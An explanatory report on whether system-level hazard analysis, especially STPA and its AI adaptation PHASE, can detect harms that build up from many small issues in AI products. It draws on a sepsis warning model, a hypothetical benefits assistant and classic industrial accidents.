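# Whether system-level hazard analysis can catch harms from accumulated small issues in AI products

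## What system-level hazard analysis is and what counts as an accumulated harm

System-level hazard analysis looks for dangers in a product by examining its software, the people who build and use it, the organisations they work for, and how all of these affect one another. It comes from safety engineering, and aviation, defence and car companies widely use its best-known method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to products built on machine learning, calling the result Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They think one use for it is finding harms that no single team would notice, because each team sees only a small problem in its own part.

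An imaginary assistant on a public benefits office's website answers claimants' questions from a stored copy of the office's rules. The data team refreshes that copy every four weeks because the rules seldom change. The model team has measured how often the assistant misstates the stored rules and found the rate very low. The interface team leaves out the link to the official page on phone screens, where space is short. The support team files complaints about missed deadlines under "user error" because that is nearly always the cause. Each of these choices is defensible, and a reviewer checking one team at a time would approve them all. Then, two days after a refresh, the legislature moves a deadline earlier. For almost four weeks, the assistant gives claimants on phones the old date without a link to check it against. Some of them miss the new deadline and lose a month's rent support, and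 the support team files their complaints as user error.

That is an accumulated harm: one that arises only from several issues together, or from many repetitions of one issue, each minor by itself.

### Losses, hazards and boundaries

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to avoid. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) include injury and property damage, but also leaked information, a damaged reputation and anything else that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon divide the losses from AI products into safety-critical, performance-related and sociotechnical ones. For an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, they list the patient's death or injury, loss of comfort and autonomy, and loss of money. For an image generator that artists use, their list includes loss of creativity and loss of diversity. Because the definition is so broad, people dispute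 whether a given AI output harmed anyone, as they would not with a plane crash, and an analyst has to settle such questions before the analysis can start.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. In the benefits office, the loss is the missed payment, and the hazard is that claimants rely on an answer that may be four weeks old and that they cannot check. That state existed from launch but did no damage until the law changed, which is largely why nobody had thought it serious.

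Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing something like "brake failure" as a hazard. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who names a component this early will easily overlook the less obvious causes.

A system is a set of components that act together towards a goal, and the analyst decides what belongs to it. The usual advice is to include whatever the designers have some control over. For AI products, this is seldom the model alone. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew their boundaries around activities such as collecting data, developing the model and using it in a clinic, because the developers they consulted could see and control little of what their models had learned.

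### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Component-level analysis means checking a dataset, model, filter or interface separately from the rest of the product. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues argue that nearly all assessment of machine learning works this way, through checks such as accuracy scores, robustness tests, explanations of outputs and simple fairness metrics. They object that no repeatable method for combining the results into an argument about the whole system is widely used, though they don't call the checks unhelpful.

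Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts with a system's components. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the analyst lists every way each component could fail, traces each failure upwards to see whether it can produce a hazard, and considers how likely and how severe it is. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA to text-to-image generators in *Beyond the ML Model* and produced a list of failure modes with risk scores.

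FMEA does consider the system, since it traces each failure's effects up to the system level. It can also cover combinations of failures, which NASA lists among its uses, although analysts usually take one failure at a time. The sample ground rules in the same handbook show where analysts tend to stop. For catastrophic hazards, two components failing together is considered credible, but three is not. Another sample rule leaves out failures caused by human error. The larger difficulty for accumulated harms is that FMEA starts from a failure, and nothing in the benefits assistant failed. An alert analyst might still enter "stored rules out of date" as a failure mode, but it would score low on likelihood and, taken alone, low on severity, so it would end up near the bottom of the list.

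An analyst using STPA starts with the losses to be prevented. The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains what and of the feedback that returns, and looks for actions, or failures to act, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The method is based on STAMP, an accident model by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in which accidents result from inadequate control and not only from failed parts. The STPA Handbook includes an example from Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the parked cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

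A control structure diagram of the benefits office would show no line from the people who change the rules to the people who refresh the copy, and none from the complaints desk to anyone. An analyst could see these gaps before any claimant missed a deadline. However, STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, which matters for one of the forms of accumulation below.

### Three forms of accumulation

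In the simplest form of accumulated harm, several issues interact at one moment. One of the PHASE case studies concerns a model being developed in the Netherlands to warn clinicians of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature infants. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and fairness. But Rismani and colleagues describe how a clinician could misread an imperfect alert or trust it too much, leading to a wrong diagnosis and possibly a death. Neither the alert's error rate nor the clinician's misunderstanding would necessarily alarm the person responsible for it.

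Harm can also build up through successive changes that wear down a safety margin. For example, the developers of an image generator might set a safety filter's threshold for their first model, then retrain the model, open it to a wider public and later add an editing tool, each time comparing the product only with the previous version. Each change reduces the safety margin only slightly, but after a few of them, nobody has tested the filter on the product as it now exists. Rismani and colleagues single out losses of this type, where retraining, updates or expanded use outpace the safeguards, as ones that analysts using conventional STPA do not typically consider.

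The problem is older than AI. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) discusses the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that the catalyst in the plant's reactors did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors up. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but no one repeated the tests. During a restart, the catalyst and ethylbenzene reacted, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

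The last form is one small harm repeated over many uses or many people. Jatho and colleagues use facial recognition as an example. If the police ran a system that is right 99.9% of the time once on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City, it would misidentify 5,400 of them on average. Accuracy above 99% for every demographic group does not show that the system is fair, because one group's error rate could be 0.1% and another's 0.9%, which is nine times as high.

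A "small" issue can be an error rate that seems minor or a single harm that is slight. When police arrest someone because of a false match, the harm to that person is serious, even though the error rate looked minor to whoever approved it. In other products each harm is slight, such as a mildly demeaning picture or a few lost minutes, and only the total is serious. In both cases, the analyst needs to know how often the harm happens. Without frequencies, an analyst can record that a false match is possible but can't tell whether to expect five or five thousand. Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA themselves, conclude that for systems working at scale one must also consider how often they enter hazardous states.

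### Four meanings of "catch"

Whether system-level hazard analysis can catch such harms depends on what "catch" means. It can mean at least four things: an analyst lists the hazard before release, someone recognises it while it is present in operation, investigators find its causes, or someone with the power to change things is led to act.

The Moerdijk accident shows that a harm can be explained afterwards even if nobody foresaw it or recognised it as it happened. The plant had barriers against runaway reactions, but nobody had foreseen one between ethylbenzene and the catalyst, because designers and operators believed that the two would not react. Nobody recognised the reaction when it came because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hot spots, and the operators took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal start-up. The causes emerged only afterwards, and Leveson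 worked through them with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the STAMP-based method for investigating past accidents.

The explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, which Leveson also discusses, is an example for the remaining sense of "catch". Company audits had caught the problem in the sense of recognising serious risks in operation, but no intervention followed before the explosion. Management did not welcome reports of safety problems, and the culture discouraged staff from passing them upwards.

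If a trial finds that analysts using one method write down more hazards than analysts using another, that is evidence about how well each method works for listing hazards. It doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed those hazards in a running product or acted on them.

### The claim and the main doubts

The claim this report examines comes from the PHASE paper. In the first version, from October 2024, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon wrote that harms can stem from an accumulation of issues that different people consider minor. They list four "affordances", or things the method enables an analyst to do. The first is to detect system-level hazards, including those from the "accumulation of disparate issues". The other three are to account explicitly for social factors, to trace a harm to the people who can mitigate it, and to keep watching for new hazards as the product changes.

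Their reasoning is partly organisational. Many groups in different institutions build an AI product and have little contact with one another, so unsafe states can accumulate between groups without anyone detecting or managing them. Their reasoning also rests on the form of the analysis. A loss scenario, which describes how an unsafe action could occur and lead to a loss, may involve several control actions or feedback links. An analyst can therefore record that a harm needs both a gap in the training data and a user's misunderstanding, instead of having to choose a single cause.

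Of the four senses of catching, "detection" here means listing, the monitoring affordance concerns recognition, and tracing concerns causes. Tracing also helps with action to the extent that it identifies who could act, but Rismani and colleagues concede that adopting the method takes a company that values safety and will spend money on it. Among the forms of accumulation, the claim fits interacting issues best and successive changes fairly well, but none of the four affordances deals with repetition itself.

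There are three reasons to doubt that system-level hazard analysis can catch accumulated harms. First, analysts may not foresee the harmful combination. Jatho and colleagues say that an STPA is limited by the experts on the team, much more so than a conventional safety analysis, and Leveson herself holds that growing complexity makes designers less able to predict how components will interact. Second, thirty minor issues make 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and over a billion possible sets, so any workable method must skip nearly all of them and may skip a harmful one. Third, some harms fall outside the product's boundary, where Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that designers have only partial control or none.

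## Why individually acceptable problems can combine into a hazard

### Four stages at 90%

Suppose an answer from the benefits assistant succeeds only if the software finds the right rule, the model states it correctly, the screen shows the whole answer, and the claimant understands it. A separate team tests each of these four stages, and each stage succeeds 90% of the time. If failures at different stages are independent, the product succeeds in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. It falls well short of an 80% target even though every team meets a 90% target. To reach 80%, each stage would need a success rate of about 94.6%. With ten stages, even 95% each would give only about 60%.

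In that chain, a single failure spoils the answer, whereas a harm has to get past every safeguard. If four independent safeguards each stop 90% of the dangerous cases that reach them, only one case in 10,000 gets through. So a team can reasonably accept a safeguard that misses one dangerous case in ten when there are three more behind it.

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move about, and an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people who work directly with a patient or a machine. Others come from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers create through their decisions. The problems that build up are mostly latent conditions, and Reason notes that the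 decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. People inside the organisation rarely notice these conditions, because a hole in one slice usually does no damage. A latent condition can lie dormant for years until it combines with an active failure and a local trigger to cause an accident.

### When one flaw makes another worse

Both calculations assumed that failures are independent, but in real products they often aren't. This can raise or lower the four-stage chain's success rate, which is 90% if all the stages fail on the same hard questions and 60% if no two ever fail on the same question. The effect on layered safeguards can be much larger, because four safeguards that all miss the same cases let through one in ten instead of one in 10,000.

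Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from aviation. Engineers had designed an aircraft's environmental control system to clear smoke from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the same fault shut down the unit that powered the smoke-clearing system, so the system's valves could not move and the safeguard was unavailable.

A safeguard can also change how people behave. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first failed. In the 1986 Challenger accident, the first seal failed and led the second to fail too. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the spare seal had also made the managers overconfident, which contributed to their decision to launch in cold weather.

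False alarms have a similar effect. A hypothetical warning system for infections in newborns flags 90% of infected infants and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. On a ward where 10 of every 1,000 infants are infected, it gives 9 true alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 infants, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false. In a trial where most alarms were genuine, clinicians acted on 90% of them. Multiplying the two rates predicts that they will respond to about 8 of the 10 infections. But after some weeks of false alarms, they act on only half of the alarms and so respond to between 4 and 5 infections. The system still flags 90% of infections, as its developers promised, and the clinicians' recorded response rate is still the 90% from the trial, so neither figure reflects the decline.

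Reason lists untrustworthy alarms among the long-lasting holes in a system's defences. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), describes their effect in the control room of an American nuclear plant in 1979. When an instrument showed a sharp rise in reactor pressure, the operators assumed the instrument was faulty. Perrow thinks this was reasonable, since other instruments were faulty. So many alarms were sounding and blinking that the operators had to switch some off.

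Safety engineers have long known that failures can depend on each other, but they can allow only for the dependencies they have identified. In her slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson objects that probabilistic risk assessment requires failures to be independent, and adds that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing it could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only accidents. A fair test would also count the systems that were predicted to be low-risk and had no accidents.

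### Small failures and warnings nobody could pick out

Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" on Three Mile Island, where more than half of the reactor's core melted. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators, acting on their training, made matters worse. Perrow calls this combined effect "negative synergy", in which "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". In his theory, the failures that accumulate are small ones of equipment, design, procedures and people.

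He thinks this happens mainly in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or take back a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways, so people can at least understand what is going wrong.

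Nobody at Three Mile Island saw the accident coming, partly because a relief valve had stuck open while its indicator in the control room read "closed". The indicator showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve. There had also been warnings. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the emergency cooling water too soon, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The Ohio plant was running at about 9% of capacity, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had built both reactors, wrote a memo about the operators' mistake. The memo moved slowly between departments until someone asked a manager about it at the water cooler and got an ambiguous answer.

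Perrow doesn't blame the people who handled the memo. Everyone did their job, and the memo was one low-priority item among many. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety events a year from utilities and had no good way of analysing them. No one could tell which warnings had mattered until after the accident.

### Parts that work as designed

Unlike Perrow's account, in which something always fails, Leveson's accident model, STAMP, allows for accidents in which nothing fails. The clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

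Leveson and Thomas explain how this happened. The engines had to stop as soon as the craft touched down, so engineers fitted the legs with very sensitive sensors. It was normal for these sensors to send false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, and it registered the false signals as a landing. Each of these choices is easy to defend, and every part met its specification.

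STAMP treats such a case as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a program, a pilot or a government minister, acts on a picture of what it controls, which Leveson calls a process model, and updates it through feedback. Accidents happen when nobody enforces a necessary limit on how the parts behave, often because a controller's process model no longer matches reality. Gaps in control accumulate unnoticed because the feedback that would have revealed them is missing. In one example from Leveson and colleagues, a health minister has received no reports of trouble with a town's water and therefore believes that the water is better than it is. Where several people control the same process, each may also assume that another is taking care of it.

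This model helps explain why component-level analysis can miss accumulated harms even when everyone does it well. Leveson and Thomas list the assumptions behind studying parts separately and then adding up the results:

- each part operates independently;
- it behaves the same alone as it does in the whole;
- feedback loops and other indirect effects play no role;
- interactions can be studied two at a time.

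A flight simulator in Austria is a counterexample to the second assumption. It used the same certified pedals as the real aircraft, but in the simulator they kept breaking. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly. The simulator didn't reproduce this dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Testing the pedals, or buying stronger ones, would not have revealed why they broke.

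The last assumption doesn't hold for the benefits assistant. If the law changes and the stored copy is old, claimants get the wrong date, but they can check it through the link to the official page. If the law changes and the link is missing, but the stored copy is current, the date is right. An old copy without a link does no harm if the law hasn't changed. No two of these three conditions are enough to make anyone miss a deadline, so a reviewer who checked every pair would find nothing serious.

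### How a safety margin wears away

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk in Denmark, offered an explanation of how a safe system becomes dangerous in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rules and targets always leave people some freedom in how they do their work, and people use it to try small variations. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But workers look for easier methods and managers press for cheaper ones, so over time the work drifts towards the boundary of what is safe.

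Here savings of effort and money accumulate, and most of them are sensible. Rasmussen's main example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He traces the accident to decisions about equipment on the ship, truck loads, passenger numbers, berths at two ports, crew working patterns and the schedule. Different people made these decisions at different times, each looking after their own part of the business.

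People inside such a system struggle to see the drift for two reasons. When a system has several layers of defence, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. The safe limits of one person's work also depend on what others have already done to the remaining defences. A loading manager who has worked the same way for years may now be working unsafely because someone else altered the ship.

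Rasmussen cites court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl to argue that these accidents happened because pressure to cut costs had moved whole organisations toward an accident, not because independent failures happened to coincide. If he is right, multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards will tend to underestimate the chance that they all fail, since the same pressure weakens all of them. Removing the immediate trigger of an accident would also do little good, because he expects that another trigger would have set it off later.

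In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related but more unsettling problem at NASA. Nobody had the whole picture in the Zeebrugge case, but the engineers and managers who worked on the space shuttle had repeatedly studied the damage to the O-rings and officially accepted it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

When hot gas first eroded an O-ring, the erosion violated the design. NASA tested the joint, thought it understood the cause and flew again, and the next launch went well. When the erosion came back, the second seal held. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". In her account, precedents accumulated. Reviewers took what the previous review had accepted as their standard, so no single step looked large.

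She explains that this did not alarm anyone because the shuttle was an experimental vehicle. In her chapter *System Effects*, she writes that many of its parts had anomalies on every mission, so an eroded seal didn't stand out. AHRQ PSNet (2005), a patient safety site that summarises her book, adds that knowledge was split among separate and rather secretive groups. Some engineers did see the danger. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, recounts that hours before the accident, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F. By then NASA had a long record of successful flights to weigh against that advice.

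### Too many combinations to list

Nobody can check by hand every way that a product's minor issues might combine. Twenty issues make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and, counting every group of two or more, 1,048,555 combinations. At ten minutes each, an analyst would need about 190 hours for the triples alone and about 87 working years for all the combinations. These figures ignore the order and timing of events. Combinatorial testing reduces the work of a direct search, but not enough to make a full review by hand possible.

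The nuclear industry had encountered this problem by 1981. Perrow notes that the possible accidents with several causes were almost limitless, but that operators trained only for accidents the plant's designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause.

An analyst who starts from a hazard and works back can avoid examining most of the listed issues. In the benefits office, the hazard is an old answer that claimants cannot check. For it to arise, the stored copy must be older than the law, so the analyst asks how the data team learns of changes to the law and finds that it doesn't. Claimants must also lack another source, which leads the analyst to the missing link on phones. Finally, the problem must go unnoticed, which leads to the complaints filed as user error. The search finds four of the twenty issues, which form only 11 combinations of two or more. The analyst never has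 to consider the slow-loading page or the awkward button, because neither can contribute to this hazard.

This works only if the hazard is on the analyst's list. If the team lists only "the assistant misstates the stored rules", every question will be about the model's accuracy, and the search will only reproduce the reassuring accuracy figure that the model team already had.

The model of the system must also include the relevant links. If an analyst draws the boundary around the software, the legislature is left out, and the analysis cannot show that a link from it to the data team is missing. An analyst of the Mars Polar Lander could easily have listed "the engines stop too early" as a hazard and traced it back to the touchdown signal, then to the sensors on the legs. But the analyst would still have needed to hear from someone who knew that the sensors gave false signals, and from someone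 who knew that the software started early. Jatho and colleagues worked with a sociologist on one of their two STPA studies of machine learning and thought that the sociologist's involvement helped both.

### How much anyone can foresee

Perrow and Leveson draw opposite conclusions from this. Perrow argues that some interactions are impossible to foresee, and that better training, equipment and warnings cannot prevent the resulting accidents. He therefore wants society to abandon or shrink some of the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, and to redesign others so that their parts interact more simply and problems spread less easily.

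Leveson and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They point out that Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as both complex and tightly coupled, although airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he placed among the simpler systems, has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted he might have judged some systems' complexity by their accident records. But he also cites a later study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory, so the evidence is inconclusive.

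They also say that Perrow treats redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra checks, as the only way to make a system safer. They agree with him that redundancy adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. But designers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify the system, loosen the coupling between its parts or add an interlock that makes a dangerous action impossible.

For accumulated harms, the most important argument in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) is that analysing hazards can prevent whole classes of accident, even though it is usually impossible to predict every accident scenario in a complex system. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

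The two sides agree more than they seem to. Neither believes that an analyst can list every sequence of events, and both recommend looser coupling. Both use the example of air traffic control, where rules that keep aircraft well apart give people time to correct mistakes. They still disagree about how much danger remains after good design.

Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island partly supports Leveson. A melting core was a known hazard, and an analyst working back from it could have asked how the operators would know whether the relief valve was closed and whether water covered the core. They had no direct reading of either, a flaw someone could have found without predicting the accident. An engineer at another utility had described the accident's dynamics remarkably well in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977. So this interaction was foreseeable, though it was very hard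 to pick out from everything else that might have gone wrong.

This is easy to say with hindsight, and the remedies had problems of their own. An official at Babcock & Wilcox was reluctant to encourage a water-level indicator because it would increase other problems. The new operating instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and ended up close to the old ones. Perrow is still right that anything a designer adds to control a hazard can interact with the rest of the system.

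The lifeboat argument is strong for issues that interact at one moment, as long as the combination ends in a hazard that someone has listed. Requiring every answer about a deadline to show the age of the stored copy and a link to the official page, including on phones, would protect many claimants from a late or botched refresh and probably from some causes that nobody has thought of. This safeguard would not prevent outcomes missing from the list, and it could itself fail unexpectedly, so Perrow's pessimism is justified in those cases.

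Analysts need less foresight when problems accumulate through successive changes. After the work of Rasmussen and Vaughan, they should expect safety margins to shrink, even if they can't say which change will be one too many. Perrow attributes Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes and does not count them as true system accidents. STAMP covers drift, and one suitable control is to require the team to retest against the original standard after each change. Such a rule is hard to keep in force. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of which had a back-up. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in place that allowed the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems in those components.

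The dispute has little to do with repeated errors. Perrow's argument about unforeseeable interactions does not apply to the 5,400 false matches among New York's adults, because one multiplication was enough to predict them. Leveson's argument applies only if the designers express the limit on false matches as a number. A rule that the system must never produce a false match is useless when some are certain. The designers have to decide how many are tolerable and make sure that someone counts them.

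## How the analysis is carried out on an AI product

STPA has four steps: defining the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, listing the unsafe control actions, and writing loss scenarios that explain how those actions could happen. An analyst using PHASE follows the same steps but looks for different things in each. Rismani and colleagues applied the steps to the sepsis warning system mentioned earlier, which is a good example because its developers have published the model's performance.

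### The warning system

Late-onset sepsis starts after the first week of life, usually from bacteria in the infant's surroundings. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions in newborns, and laboratory tests often detect it late. Doctors therefore tend to give antibiotics as soon as they suspect it, although early antibiotics have harmful side effects. A reliable warning would give them more time.

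Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, used the records of very premature infants admitted between 2008 and 2019. They compared 292 infants who had a positive blood culture, the standard test for sepsis, with 1,497 who did not. Their model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and it estimates each infant's risk from minute-by-minute readings of heart rate and blood oxygen. When doctors first suspected sepsis, the model rated an infected infant as higher risk than an uninfected one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a simulation with hourly predictions over each infant's whole stay, it detected at least 47% of infections before doctors had suspected them, without exceeding three alarms a day, the point at which the developers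 expected staff to tire of them.

At the time of the PHASE case study, the system was running in the background for research, and doctors were not acting on its output. The part of the analysis about doctors and alarms therefore concerns simulated use.

### Step 1: losses, boundaries and hazards

The analyst first identifies who has a stake in the system and what they value, then restates each value as a loss. For the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues name the infants, their parents, the doctors and nurses, the hospital's management and the development team. Their detailed case study lists five losses: an infant's life or health, time, the reputation of the doctors and the hospital, patients' privacy, and the quality of the care and the technology. The researchers generally recommend four to six losses, and never more than ten.

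PHASE adds a deliberate search for social harms, because most guidance on STPA concerns physical danger. Rismani and colleagues send the analyst to published lists of the harms that algorithms cause, to regulations, and to the communities affected. In the sepsis case, this search produced only one loss that they class as social, which was privacy. The list of losses omits unfair treatment, although a later loss scenario describes a model that works less well for some groups of infants. The researchers file that scenario under quality, which they relabel "equity" at that point. They concede that PHASE can't force analysts to be exhaustive, but argue that writing down the losses first makes an omission visible and open to challenge. That was true here, since comparing the list with the scenario shows that fairness should have been listed as a separate loss.

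The analyst also draws the system's boundaries in this step. In PHASE, these boundaries follow the work of developing and using the product. For the sepsis system, the three boundaries enclose data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and use on the ward. An analyst can draw more or fewer boundaries, depending on the losses.

Each boundary then gets its own hazards. A well-formed hazard names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it could lead to. The sepsis study has thirteen:

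- Five concern the training data, which might break privacy rules, contain wrong labels, be too small, have a poor balance of infected and healthy infants, or include signs that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis.
- Five concern the model, which might perform badly, be impossible to interpret, or go through an inadequate evaluation of its performance, its interpretability, or its privacy and fairness.
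- Three concern the ward, where a doctor might misunderstand the output, wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or diagnose it too late.

The hazard about signs of suspicion shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Doctors who suspect an infection order more tests, so a model trained on those orders would learn to detect the doctors' suspicion. It would score well on old records but give little early warning. Van den Berg and colleagues took care to leave such variables out.

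Splitting the product this way has a drawback. If the system is the whole hospital ward, a model that performs badly is one possible cause of a late diagnosis. In the sepsis study, the model's poor performance is a hazard within the model-development boundary, and the late diagnosis is a separate hazard within another. Rismani and colleagues reply that shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so a hazard in one can still lead to a loss in another. But the analyst has to follow those connections, and some are hard to see in the diagrams drawn in the next step.

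### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure consists of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions down to a controlled process, and feedback comes back up. Besides its process model, the controller has a control algorithm, which it uses to decide what actions to send. A horizontal arrow shows other information that passes between parts of the system without constraining any of them.

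*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions for control, taken from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A doctor on the sepsis ward has the goal of treating infected infants quickly without giving others needless antibiotics. The doctor can act by ordering a blood culture or prescribing, and can observe the infant, the monitors, the laboratory results and the alarm. Most doctors also have a sound model of the disease, but their model of the warning system may be much poorer, since they may not know what triggers the alarm or how often it misses an infection.

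The warning system's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the system, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use it, the system constrains what they do, so Rismani and colleagues place it above the doctor and treat the alarm as a control action. PHASE changes the second step to allow a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and the analyst draws both versions. For the ward, the first diagram contains two control actions and the second contains three.

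Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who wrongly draws a control action as feedback will miss it in the step on unsafe control actions, but should find the same problem when looking for missing or delayed feedback. The larger benefit of drawing both versions is probably that someone has to find out the hospital's policy.

The other two diagrams show how the model was made. In the data diagram, a collection team and a processing team, which were the same people on this project, deal with the manager of the hospital's database. The diagram does not include clinicians or privacy staff. In the model development diagram, the data scientists control the choice of model, the fine-tuning of its settings and the simulation of its performance. A horizontal arrow shows that a physician advises them, and the dataset is also an input.

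To find missing feedback, an analyst can start from each controller's responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs a measurement of wheel speed to detect one. The same reasoning works for the sepsis model's developers. They are responsible for a model that suits the infants on the ward, so they have to know which kinds of infant the training data leave out. Only the people who prepared the data can tell them, and if no arrow in the diagram carries that information, the analyst has found a gap before listing any unsafe actions.

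### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each control action in turn and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- the controller doesn't provide it when it is needed;
- the controller provides it when it is unsafe, or provides a wrong version of it;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long, which applies only to actions that last for some time.

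Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete, although each has subtypes. For example, a dose can be too large or too small. An analyst who fills in all four columns has therefore covered every way the action itself could be unsafe, but may still have missed a situation in which it is unsafe.

For the ward, Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions across the three control actions in the version where doctors must use the system. In outline they are:

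| Control action | Not provided | Provided when unsafe | Wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders a blood culture | An infant needs the test and doesn't get it | The doctor orders an unnecessary test | The order comes too early or too late |
| Doctor diagnoses and prescribes | An infected infant gets no treatment | The doctor treats an infant after misreading the signs | Treatment starts too early or too late |
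| System raises an alarm | The risk is high and there is no alarm | The alarm is false, or there are too many alarms | The alarm comes too late |

Duration would matter for a course of antibiotics, which can end too soon.

A complete entry names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. An example is "The doctor orders a blood culture too late when an infant has early sepsis, which leads to a late diagnosis." The context must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes. If the doctor thought the infant was healthy, that belief is a cause, and causes are covered in the next step.

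Two rules in the handbook are useful for catching accumulated harms. The first is that an analyst may not drop an unsafe action because a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas want the analysis to cover the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work. So "no alarm when the risk is high" stays in the table even though an experienced nurse might notice the infection anyway. Teams often judge their own problem minor because they expect someone else to catch its consequences, and this rule rules out that reasoning. The second is that an analyst who finds an unsafe action that doesn't fit any listed hazard should treat it as a sign that a hazard is missing and go back to the first step.

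Rismani and colleagues found that this step needed little modification for AI. They sort the unsafe actions in their case studies into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams. They add that whether an action is unsafe often depends more on its social setting than on its exact timing. The sepsis study has 33 unsafe control actions across all three boundaries: nine for the data, twelve for the model and twelve for the ward.

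### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may break down, use a poor decision method, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or have a wrong process model. If the process model is wrong, the analyst asks what feedback was missing, late, incorrect or misread, and why. A separate group of scenarios covers cases in which the controller does the right thing but the action doesn't have its intended effect, as when a doctor orders a blood culture and the laboratory loses the sample.

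Applying this to the ward produced scenarios such as a late alarm that leaves the doctor believing an infant is at low risk, and an alert that gives no guidance on what to do. Another scenario was alarm fatigue, in which doctors miss a true alarm after many false or unimportant ones. This is a harm that accumulates through repetition. The scenarios for the data included a team that never asked physicians which data to collect. In one scenario for the model, developers optimised overall accuracy at the expense of what mattered clinically.

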